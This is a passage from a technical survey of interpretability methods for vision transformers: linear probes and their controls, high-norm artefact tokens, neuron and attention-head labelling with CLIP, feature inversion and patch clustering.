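The classifier readout can rank only the classes in a model's final layer, and on the patch tokens of some models it gives misleading results. A linear probe avoids both problems. An analyst can train one to predict any labeled property, such as whether a patch contains an edge. The probe also works on inverted models, because it learns from the labels which sign counts as evidence. But a sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns that have little to do with what the network learned, so most of the care in a probing study goes into controls.

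### Fitting the probe

1. Choose a property and label it, with one label per image ("contains an animal") or one per patch ("mean depth of this square").
2. Choose the tokens. For a property of the whole image, use the CLS token or the mean of the patch tokens. For a property of a patch, use that patch's token.
3. Choose the blocks, and the point within each block. The usual point is the hidden state at the end of the block, with a separate probe for every block.
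4. Run the model over all images without changing its weights, and store the hidden states.
5. Split the data by image. The patches of one photograph resemble each other, so all of them must fall on the same side of the split.
6. Fit the probe on the training images, choose its settings and the best block on validation images, and measure its accuracy on test images.

For $n$ hidden states $h_i$ with labels $y_i$, the probe's weights $W$ and bias $c$ minimise

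$$L(W,c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + c)_{y_i} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

In a base model, $W$ has one row of 768 numbers per label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. For a quantity such as depth, the squared error $(w \cdot h_i + c - y_i)^2$ replaces the logarithm. Scaling every coordinate to the same spread before training helps, because the penalty otherwise affects large and small coordinates unevenly.

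Anyone studying errors should also compute the probe's test accuracy separately for images that the model misclassifies, because a probe can be right on 95% of all images and still fail on these.

### Controls

A linear probe on 768 coordinates can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 769 hidden states, barring coincidences such as duplicates. Perfect accuracy on a small training set is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode the label. Refitting the probe with scrambled labels shows how much it can memorise. The refitted probe's accuracy on test images should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information is leaking from the training set into the test set.

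A harder version of this control assigns random labels to something that recurs in the test images, such as species. Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks for language models in 2019. If a probe separates dangerous from harmless animals, the analyst can randomly split the same species into two groups and train a second probe to predict the group. If the second probe does as well on new photographs of those species, the first may have learned only the label for each species, and the model need not represent danger at all. The analyst can also check for this by testing the first probe on species absent from the training set.

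Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Whatever the probe recovers from this network comes from the pixels, the position vectors or the mixing of tokens, so only the gap in probe performance between the trained and untrained networks reflects learning.

A simple baseline may predict a probe's target without any network. In indoor photographs the floor near the camera is usually at the bottom, so a patch's position alone predicts some of its depth. For probes that predict position, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports the error of always guessing the centre of the image. On a grid of 14 × 14 patches, that guess is wrong by 5.35 patches on average, so a probe with an error of 5 patches has learned almost nothing.

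Finally, the probe's capacity affects how its results can be interpreted. If a small neural network replaces the linear classifier, it can compute the property itself from simpler features in the hidden state, so its success is weaker evidence about the form in which the model holds the information.

### Edges and depth in ViT-B/16

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used several of these controls on a ViT-B/16 trained only on class labels. One set of probes, trained on 200 photographs, predicted whether a patch overlaps a contour that most human annotators had drawn. Another set, trained on 675 photographs of indoor scenes, predicted the mean depth of a patch. Every probe had 769 parameters and read one patch token at a time. Sanghavi also trained small neural networks with 197,000 parameters on the same tokens.

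The score for edges is average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks edge patches above other patches. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of edge patches in the test set. The score for depth is the mean error in metres.

| After block | Edges, trained model | Edges, random weights | Depth error, trained model | Depth error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
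| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.09 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

After block 12, the edge score of 0.617 is only slightly higher than the 0.593 from an untrained network (see the random-weight columns), though it looks well above chance. The advantage from training is large in the middle of the network but has nearly disappeared by this point. Most of the rise comes early, and the score already reaches 0.817 after block 3.

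Sanghavi mainly concludes that edges are easiest to decode after block 5 and depth two to three blocks later, as in the visual cortex, where local structure comes before spatial layout. The results don't support this order well. The depth error is the same after block 5 as after block 8 (0.0875 in normalised units). For the small neural networks, depth was best after block 6 and edges after blocks 6 and 7, so edges did not peak before depth. A safer conclusion is that both properties are easiest to decode in the middle blocks and become harder to decode towards the end.

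The linear probes did slightly better than the neural networks on both tasks, with 0.833 against 0.826 for edges and 0.88 m against 0.92 m for depth. Sanghavi reasonably takes this as evidence that the information is linearly accessible. But the neural networks probably overfitted, so their results don't rule out further information encoded nonlinearly.

### Where to place the probe

A block can be probed at several places besides its final hidden state. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on the CLS token of one base-size ViT, using 11 image collections. The table gives the best accuracy over all blocks for a collection of ordinary pet photographs and for small images with added speckle noise, which are much further from the pretraining data. It uses the same symbols as the block equations and the MLP layer's keys.

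| Point in the block | Pets | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention, $\mathrm{LN}(x^{b-1})$ | 88.4% | 59.8% |
| Attention update, $a^b$ | 88.3% | 61.9% |
| State after attention, $\tilde{x}^b$ | 89.5% | 60.3% |
| Normalised input to the MLP layer, $\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}^b)$ | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Match with each key, before the nonlinearity | 88.5% | 59.9% |
| Match with each key, after the nonlinearity | 83.5% | 63.4% |
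| MLP update, $m^b$ | 85.8% | 58.0% |
| Hidden state, $x^b$ | 89.2% | 59.8% |

The activations after the nonlinearity were best on 7 of the 11 collections, all of which had noise, blur, drawings or similar changes. They were worst on the pet photographs. Odonnat and colleagues recommend the normalised input to the MLP layer when the shift from the pretraining data is hard to judge. The activations after the nonlinearity have four times as many coordinates as the hidden state, so the probe has more features to use. The extra coordinates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the values before the nonlinearity have just as many and did no better than the hidden state.

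*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, used nearly 90,000 probes across 15 vision models and 18 collections. The activations gave the best result in 64.8% of the 270 pairs of model and collection, and the usual hidden state in only 5.9%. The gain from choosing the best place to probe grew with the difficulty of the collection (rank correlation 0.87). The best place also moved to earlier blocks when the team corrupted the test images more severely.

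The two studies disagree about which depth is best. In the first, probes on the activations did best in the middle blocks and much worse in the last ones when the shift was strong. In the second, the last block was most often the best. The first study read the CLS token of one model, while the second averaged the patch tokens of many, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Always probing the activations of the last block beat the standard choice in only 63.7% of pairs. Both studies also chose the best places to probe by test accuracy, so their maximum gains are somewhat optimistic.

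*Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe on all blocks instead of one. Each block supplies its CLS token and the mean of its patch tokens, which gives 24 vectors for a 12-block model. A small attention layer with a learned query combines these into a weighted sum, which a linear classifier takes as input. Over 20 datasets, accuracy was on average 5.54 percentage points higher than with a standard linear probe. Fitting a linear classifier to the vectors joined end to end was unstable when many blocks were included. The attention probe relied mostly on late blocks for natural-image datasets and more on middle blocks for specialised ones.

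These studies aim to find useful features for new tasks, not to explain errors. The attention layer of Ciernik and colleagues has about 4.7 million weights in a base model, and its weighting changes from image to image, so it can combine evidence in ways that the vision transformer never does. Plain linear probes on the hidden states remain the better tool for finding where a piece of information first appears or disappears, since all blocks share the same coordinates.

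### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

Probes also exposed a problem with the tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, often on empty background. The tokens at these spots had norms (vector lengths) about ten times those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens made up 2.37% of patch tokens, appeared around block 15 of 40, and came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

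Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what these artefact tokens contain. One probe predicted the token's place in the grid, another its patch's pixels, and others the class of the whole image. The probes predicted position and pixels less accurately from artefact tokens than from ordinary ones, but predicted the class more accurately. The difference in class accuracy was greatest for fine distinctions. Probes identified the model of a car in 10.8% of images from an ordinary token, 85.2% from an artefact token, and 91.5% from the CLS token. The researchers concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

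Later studies repeated parts of this on other models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) compared artefact tokens with a patch from the centre of the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues treated the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as artefacts in every model.

| Model and study | Position: ordinary / artefact | ImageNet class: ordinary / artefact | ImageNet class: CLS |
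|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, Darcet | 41.7% / 22.8% | 65.8% / 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DINOv2 giant, Baxevanakis | 45.5% / 7.6% | 50.0% / 68.3% | 81.6% |
| DINOv2 large, Jiang | – | 73.3% / 84.5% | 85.6% |
| OpenCLIP base, Baxevanakis | 6.8% / 8.2% | 59.2% / 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3 medium, Baxevanakis | 7.5% / 7.1% | 69.2% / 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2 small, Baxevanakis | 28.1% / 19.2% | 55.6% / 57.0% | 74.8% |

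The advantage of artefact tokens in predicting the class is consistent across models. Their loss of position information is clear only in the giant model, because in OpenCLIP and DeiT3 position is hard to predict even from ordinary tokens. The pixel probe is more informative for those two models, with an error 72% higher for artefact tokens in OpenCLIP and 88% higher in DeiT3. Both networks are small, so size alone doesn't determine whether artefacts appear, although Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the three largest DINOv2 models. The pattern doesn't extend to hierarchical transformers, which merge patches as they process the image. In one of them, the position of high-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly.

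Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) concluded instead, in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, that high-norm tokens mainly carry texture and background. But they analysed one block of the small DINOv2 model, and neither Darcet nor Baxevanakis found real artefacts in that model. They selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, which returns tokens even when none are artefacts, so the tokens they studied were probably ordinary.

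Two studies have traced how the artefacts form. In an OpenCLIP model, Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer were strongly active at all artefact positions. They could move the artefacts by moving these activations to other patches. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced earlier steps in the process in the large DINOv2 model. The affected patches first attended unusually strongly to the CLS token, around blocks 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply from about block 17, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to them a little later. Blocking all attention from patches to the CLS token cut the affected patches' mean norm from 523 to 124. Ordinary background tokens stayed near 50, so this route accounts for much of the effect but not all. In the ViT-B/32 of Vilas and colleagues, by contrast,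 the same cut left the class information in the patch tokens unchanged.

Darcet and colleagues removed the high norms from the patch tokens by training models with registers, a few extra tokens that the model discards at the end. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining by adding one empty token and moving the activations of the neurons responsible for the high norms there.

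### What this means for maps of an image

A map that colours each patch by its readout is reliable only if each token describes its own patch, and artefact tokens don't. If a probe finds "zebra" in a patch of empty sky, the token may hold a summary of the whole photograph, so the readout doesn't show that the model mistook the sky for a zebra.

Before drawing such a map, the analyst should plot the token norms in more than one block and mark the outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw bright spots in the attention maps of the large DINOv2 model but no matching high norms in its output. Ma and colleagues found very high norms in that model one block earlier, followed by a sharp drop in the last block, which may explain the mismatch. The outliers can then stay in the map as marked gaps, since filling them in from neighbouring patches would add values that were never measured.

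After the outliers are masked, the remaining tokens still carry some global information. In the giant DINOv2 model, a probe predicted the correct ImageNet class from a single ordinary token in 65.8% of images. Some of those tokens lay on the object, but attention also spreads information to the others. A position or pixel probe can test how much local detail a token has kept.

Registers produce clean attention maps, but in a large model a clean map doesn't show which parts of the image determined the answer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the CLS token in the last attention layer to either patches alone or registers alone. In the small and base DINOv2 models, patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models, patches alone reproduced it poorly, and in the giant model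 registers alone came closer than patches did. For one image with a tidy attention map, the part of the output that came from patches was unrelated in direction to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009).

### Probes compared with the classifier readout

Vilas and colleagues tested whether probes can show what a model relies on. They trained a separate classifier for every token position and layer of a ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. For each image, they ranked the tokens by how high the probes placed the correct class. They then removed tokens one step at a time, starting from either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked, and measured the model's accuracy after each step. If the probe scores track importance, removing high-scoring tokens should reduce accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones.

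In some inner layers, the probes decoded the class more accurately than the readout from the model's own classifier. But the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision, while the importance scores that Vilas and colleagues derived from the classifier did. Using those importance scores, they could remove up to 60% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

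The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the classifier readout. Its importance scores measured how much the correct class would gain in the CLS token if that token attended more to a given patch, rather than just ranking classes within each patch token. They therefore included information about how a patch's contents reach the output, which the probe scores lacked. Ten images per class is also very little data for fitting 768 weights, and noisy scores are poor predictors. The experiment does show that high decoding accuracy doesn't indicate importance, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the choice of classifier.

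A probe can succeed by using information that the model doesn't use. Suppose that the hidden states have two coordinates, that one kind of image gives (5, 0.1) and another gives (5, −0.1), and that all later layers depend only on the first coordinate. The model then produces the same output for both kinds, but a probe with weights (0, 100) separates them perfectly, with outputs of 10 and −10. Training can find any direction that predicts the labels, even if the difference along it is small and later layers don't use it. Such differences are common because the running sum still carries colour, texture and position from the input.

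The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* illustrates how much a trained probe can amplify information in hidden states. The researchers used pictures of everyday objects in many artistic styles and, for each one, looked up the picture with the most similar CLS token in a late layer. The two pictures had the same style in under 1% of cases. After a trained linear map from 768 to 256 numbers was applied to the tokens, the rate was about 88%. The tokens already contained information about style, but differences between objects presumably dominated the raw distances.

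Removing a probe's direction $w$ from the hidden states can be expected to raise the probe's error whether or not the model uses the information. When Sanghavi did this for depth, the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions usually changed it by less than 1%. This contrast follows largely from geometry. Once $w$ is removed, $w \cdot h$ is zero for every patch's hidden state $h$, so the probe outputs its bias whatever the image shows. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $w$, so removing it has little effect on the probe's output. Training a new probe on the altered states would show whether depth can still be decoded from other directions. As Sanghavi acknowledges, showing that the model uses depth to classify would require an intervention that measures the change in its class scores.

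## Describing neurons, attention heads and tokens in words and pictures

A linear probe can only find a property that the analyst has already thought of and labelled. With other readouts, the analyst starts from a part of the model, such as a neuron, an attention head or a token, and looks for the word or picture that describes it best. Most use a second model, usually CLIP, to match the part to a description, so the description depends on that model too.

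### Labelling neurons

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, is a common method for describing neurons in words. It needs a large set of images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of candidate words.

1. Run the images through the model under study and record the neuron's activation on each.
2. Use CLIP to compute how well each word fits each image, as a probability $p(c \mid D)$ for word $c$ and image $D$.
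3. Give each image a weight $w_D$, close to 1 if it is among the neuron's strongest images and close to 0 otherwise.
4. Score every word and keep the best one.

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_D \log\big(1 + w_D\,(p(c \mid D) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(c)$$

An image adds nothing to the sum if its weight is 0 and adds $\log p(c \mid D)$ if its weight is 1, which is a heavy penalty when the word doesn't fit the image. The last term lowers the score of words that fit almost any image.

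Here is a toy case with four images and two words.

| Image | Weight $w_D$ | Fit of "green" | Fit of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Frog | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Red car | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "green", the sum is log(0.9 × 0.84 × 0.91 × 1) = −0.37. The word's average fit is 0.575, so with $\lambda = 1$ its score is −0.37 + 0.55 = 0.18. For "dog", the sum is log(0.1 × 0.36 × 0.99 × 1) = −3.33 and the score is −2.48. "Green" has the higher score, so the neuron gets that label. We can't tell from these four images whether the neuron responds to the colour or to nature. To find out, we would need an image of a green car or a brown field.

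Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied the method to four vision transformers with 12 blocks each: a model trained with labels, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP layer in every block, or 9,216 neurons per model. Each of these neurons is one coordinate of the layer's update and mixes all 3,072 value vectors, so its label doesn't apply to any single value vector. The candidate labels were the 20,000 most common English words, and the 113,305 images came from two standard collections.

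Only neurons that scored above the average for their layer were kept, about 310 to 330 of 768. In the first block, most of the remaining labels were colours, and the label-trained model had 19 neurons labelled "green" there. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many. The models also differed in ways that fit their training. Almost half of MAE's labelled neurons in the middle blocks had labels for textures and materials, and about a quarter of CLIP's in the late blocks had labels for activities, which captions often mention.

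A second measurement, which does not rely on the word list, also supports the shift. Dorszewski and colleagues used a separate network to rate the complexity of the five images that activated each neuron most strongly. Complexity rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle blocks, dipped, and rose again in the last.

However, their threshold is the average of each layer, so it discards more than half of the neurons in every layer, and the study can't show whether some layers are harder to describe than others. Labels also go out of date when a model changes. After fine-tuning on images of blood cells, the models had fewer distinct labels, and more of them were colours and textures.

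### How neuron labels go wrong

The method always returns a word from its list, even if none fits. If the toy list had contained only "dog" and "car", the method would have returned one of them as the label, and only a low score would have indicated the poor fit.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this limit. The method starts with ten ImageNet classes, five of which activate the neuron strongly. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general term for the best candidates. One neuron first got the label "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly. On average, 25% of the concepts the method found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

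One test of the labels measured how well a neuron's activation separates pictures of its label from other pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE scored 0.94 on both a label-trained ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.74 and 0.76. This test favours LINE because it also uses generated pictures, and LINE selects its labels using such pictures. A second test correlated each neuron's activation with how well its label fits each image. For ViT-B/16, the correlation was only 0.026 with LINE's labels and 0.007 with CLIP-Dissect's. A label can therefore describe what activates a neuron most but predict very little about its response to other images.

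The strongest images can hide a neuron's other uses. A neuron might respond strongly to tennis balls and moderately to lemons, so its top images would show only tennis balls. The analyst should also look at images from the middle of the activation range and at a random sample of those that activate the neuron at all. LINE keeps the scores of every concept it tried, which can reveal a second meaning. Sparse autoencoders instead replace neurons with learned directions, each intended to have a single meaning.

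The describing model also adds its own biases. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, put the word "ocean" on 100 satellite photographs of forests, and CLIP classified 99 of them as ocean. If such pictures were among a neuron's strongest images, CLIP-Dissect could label it "ocean" even if the model under study doesn't recognize written words. When the model under study is CLIP itself, the same bias affects both the neuron's activations and the label, and is harder to notice.

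Even a correct label doesn't show that a neuron matters for a given answer. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how each MLP neuron in a CLIP ViT-B/32 affects the output through later attention layers. Each neuron's effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. To explain one error, an analyst would first have to find the neurons that were active and influential on that image.

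### Splitting CLIP's answer among heads and patches

Attention heads in CLIP are easier to connect to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues used the running sum of the CLS token to measure the contribution of whole layers, and then divided it further. In block $b$, head $h$ adds the following amount to the image vector from token $i$, leaving out layer normalisation:

$$c_i^{b,h} = P\,A_{\mathrm{cls},i}^{b,h}\,W_{VO}^{b,h}\,x_i^{b-1}$$

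Here $A_{\mathrm{cls},i}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ is CLIP's final projection. Summing these terms over all tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing them over all heads and blocks gives the contribution of one patch. Both contributions are vectors in CLIP's shared image-text space, so their dot product with a text vector measures how much the head or patch adds in that text's direction.

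To describe a head, Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Collect the head's contribution for many images.
2. Take the dot product of every contribution with every candidate text.
3. Choose the text whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Remove that text's direction from all contributions and all remaining texts, and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 stops the algorithm from choosing near-synonyms one after another. Gandelsman and colleagues applied the algorithm to the 64 heads in the last four blocks of a ViT-L/14, using 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT as candidates. Some heads had a clear theme, such as counting, colours, letters or places. Another head's top texts were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval.

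Replacing each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 text directions, and all other terms with their averages, gave an ImageNet accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems, because a head in this model passes on only 64 numbers per token. Its output therefore varies in about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different directions would cover most of them. The ChatGPT descriptions also gave higher accuracy than random directions at every set size tested, from 10 to 60 directions, which is better evidence.

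The contributions of single patches also make useful maps. On 4,276 images with outlined objects, thresholded maps for the correct class labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best older method tested. These maps measure what the CLS token receives from each patch, whereas the inverted maps of CLIP's patch tokens reflect what the patch tokens themselves contain, so the two results are compatible.

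Many heads have no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may not represent a coherent property, that the right description may be missing from the candidates, or that some heads may have a meaning only in combination. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) suggests more simply that each head has to hold several concepts because CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns. TextSpan also returns only a list of texts, so a human or another model has to name each theme. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) therefore introduces a score for how well a head's texts agree with its assigned label. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) compared six CLIP-like models and found the larger ones generally easier to interpret.

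### Dividing a head further

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, describe directions inside a head. They split its matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = U \Sigma V^{T}$$

Each of the 64 resulting components reads one direction from a token and writes another, with a fixed strength. The method describes the written direction as a weighted sum of a few texts. In one head, the first component yielded "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". In another head, the first component yielded "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", which suggests the number two.

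This method needs no images, so a skewed image collection can't distort the labels, but the vocabulary still can. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that stands for a red apple. If the vocabulary contains only "red" and "apple", picking the closest single entry loses half of the meaning, which is why they use sums of entries. Their algorithm also rewards texts that resemble those it has already chosen. Without this reward, the sums matched the directions more closely, but the lists of chosen texts were less coherent. A coherent list is therefore partly a product of the algorithm, and the analyst should check how much of the direction the list accounts for.

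The finer division was slightly more useful in practice. On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues removed the components whose descriptions were about the background, which raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0%, and removing the same number of random components gave 45.1%.

### Heads in models without text

DINOv2 and models trained on labels have no text encoder, so their components' contributions can't be compared with phrases directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) trains a linear map $f_i$ for each component $i$, such as a head or an MLP layer, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. Each map is kept close to a rotation, because a map that stretches some directions could turn a minor property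 of a component into its main one.

The team checked the CLIP-based descriptions on the label-trained DeiT-B/16, whose own classifier can also describe its components. For each component, they compared the ten ImageNet classes chosen through CLIP with the ten chosen through the model's classifier. Only 18.5% matched, compared with 8% for a single map shared by all components and about 1% expected by chance. The mapped descriptions therefore contain some information, but most of the individual words differ.

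Balasubramanian and colleagues also found no simple match between components and properties. Several components often encoded the same property, and in larger models some responded to a property only in combination. The researchers therefore ranked components by their importance for a property instead of naming each one. This ranking was useful even though the words were unreliable. Replacing the ten components most specific to location with their averages raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT.

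### Finding a text for a hidden token

Chen and colleagues describe single tokens of CLIP. Instead of applying the final projection to an early token directly, their method first runs the token through the remaining layers, but prevents it from taking in anything from other tokens. In each remaining block, the token attends only to itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + f_V(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}))$$

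Here $f_V$ is the attention layer's linear map from a token to its value. After the last block, CLIP's projection maps the result into the shared space, and the nearest text in a chosen vocabulary becomes the description.

To test the descriptions, Chen and colleagues covered the object that a token's description named and measured how far that description fell in the token's ranking of texts. It fell 40% to 120% further than when they covered random areas of the same size. They also used the descriptions to choose tokens to edit. In the forest photographs with the word "ocean", they set to zero all tokens described as text or words. The share classified as forest rose from 1% to 98%, but removing the same number of random tokens raised it to 17%. In a second test with ten ImageNet classes and misleading labels, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 88.8%.

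These tests show that the descriptions can locate tokens that carry written text. They are weaker evidence that the descriptions can capture fine distinctions, such as between impala and ibex, because the edits treated all text-related descriptions alike. In a task about hair colour, changing the size of the vocabulary also changed the number of tokens selected for editing and the accuracy.

Switching off attention also puts the later layers in a situation that never occurred in training. Adding a little random noise after each layer improved some of the edits, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to this mismatch. It is also unclear whether the inversion of CLIP's patch tokens affects the descriptions. The team found that the areas a token drew on through attention overlapped with the named object more than random areas did. But those areas can lie far from the token's own patch,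 so the descriptions shouldn't be used to locate objects without an alignment check.

### Rebuilding the image from a hidden state

A description in words leaves out most of what a hidden state contains. Feature inversion trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input image from the hidden states. Any details the decoder reconstructs correctly must have been present in the hidden states in some form.

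*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) trains the decoder in separate pieces. For ViT-B/16, one piece maps the final tokens back to the patch vectors at the input, and another turns those vectors into pixels. The first step of a ViT is a linear map with an exact inverse in theory, but that inverse was too sensitive to small errors. Splitting the decoder saves computation, but in use each piece receives the previous piece's imperfect output, so errors can accumulate.

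Reconstructions from the last block of the ViT still showed fine detail and accurate colours. With the same method, reconstructions from DETR, a transformer that detects objects, lost background and detail with depth, and objects drifted towards typical shapes and colours. From DETR's decoder stage onwards, the pixel error was higher than for a plain average of all images, although the pictures still showed recognisable objects. Pixel error alone is therefore a poor measure of how much meaning a state holds.

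Most of the detail in the ViT's last block can no longer affect its answer, because the model classifies from the CLS token. The detail is also less surprising given that the patch tokens hold exactly as many numbers as the image has colour values, so the network doesn't have to discard anything for lack of space.

How a vision model is trained affects how much of an image can be reconstructed from its features. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained decoders on 115,000 photographs to compare SigLIP, which learns only by matching images to captions, with SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions and fill in hidden patches. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. The two models were trained on different parts of a web dataset, so the added objectives may not be the only cause. SigLIP2 was also one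 of the two models used to score the reconstructions.

The same study used the decoder to find out how colour is stored. It took pairs of images, each an original and a copy with the red and blue channels swapped, and fitted a single matrix $Q$ that maps each original token to its counterpart in the copy. The fit required $Q^TQ = I$, which preserves lengths and angles, and $QQ = I$, which means that applying $Q$ twice restores the original token. Applying $Q$ to the tokens of a new image swapped red and blue in its reconstruction, so at least this change of colour corresponds to a simple linear operation on every token.

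A decoder can also fill in detail from its own training. If most bananas in its training images are yellow, it may make a banana yellow even when the hidden state holds only the shape. A correct but ordinary detail is therefore weaker evidence of what the hidden state holds than an unusual one. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects before running them through the models. The reconstructions from the ViT kept the new colours, which the decoder could hardly have supplied on its own. In the reconstructions from DETR, colours shifted towards typical ones, and the network, the decoder or both could have caused the shift. When the model gets an image wrong, the analyst can edit the detail in question and check whether the reconstruction changes with it.

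### Clustering patches across images

Clustering works without a decoder or a text model. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) groups patch vectors from many images using k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. It then colours every patch by its cluster and compares the images side by side. If one cluster covers dogs in many photographs, the vectors probably encode something about dogs.

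Yu and colleagues tested eight models trained without labels, as well as a ViT trained with labels and CLIP, mainly on photographs with 27 kinds of labelled regions. They clustered the hidden states and also the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. The clusters usually matched the labelled regions best in the middle layers. The clusters lost fine detail in the deeper layers of CLIP and the label-trained ViT.

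A cluster can also reflect where a patch is instead of what it shows. In MAE, the keys from the bottom left corner fell into the same cluster in every image. Keys and queries showed this strongly in all the models that learn by filling in hidden patches, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, and much less in DINO. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues use the mutual information between position and cluster, divided by the entropy of the clusters:

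$$\frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}$$

The value is 0 when position gives no information about the cluster. Some dependence is normal, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so the analyst should compute the same value for the true labels and compare. The effect can also appear in hidden states. The tokens of the large DINOv3 model had strong artefacts along the image border, which may explain why it did worse in this test than the smaller base model.

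The clusters have no names, so Yu and colleagues matched each one to a labelled class in the way that maximised overall agreement. This matching can give a cluster a name that fits it badly. For the impala, an analyst could ignore the names and check whether its horn patches share a cluster with ibex horns from other photographs, and whether the horn patches of correctly classified impalas do too.

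### Concept maps that the output ignored

Named concepts can also fail when each step seems to work. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, built explanations from 25 short phrases per class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A language model proposed the phrases. To locate them, the team drew a small red circle at each point of a grid and used CLIP to measure how well each phrase fitted the marked image. This gave a matrix $S$ with one row per location and one column per phrase. They then fitted a matrix $W$ of non-negative numbers so that

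$$\bar{A} \approx S\,W^{T}$$

where $\bar{A}$ holds the model's hidden states at all locations. Each phrase thereby gets a direction in the hidden states. For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and estimates how strongly each direction is present.

In a ResNet, removing the top concepts damaged the prediction, giving a deletion score of 0.90 (higher means more damage). The team then applied the method to the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, taken one block before the end, for 500 ImageNet classes. With the reconstructed tokens, the model gave the same answer as with the originals in 98% of cases. The score for restoring the prediction by adding concepts back was 0.98. But the deletion score was only 0.02, so removing the concepts hardly changed the output.

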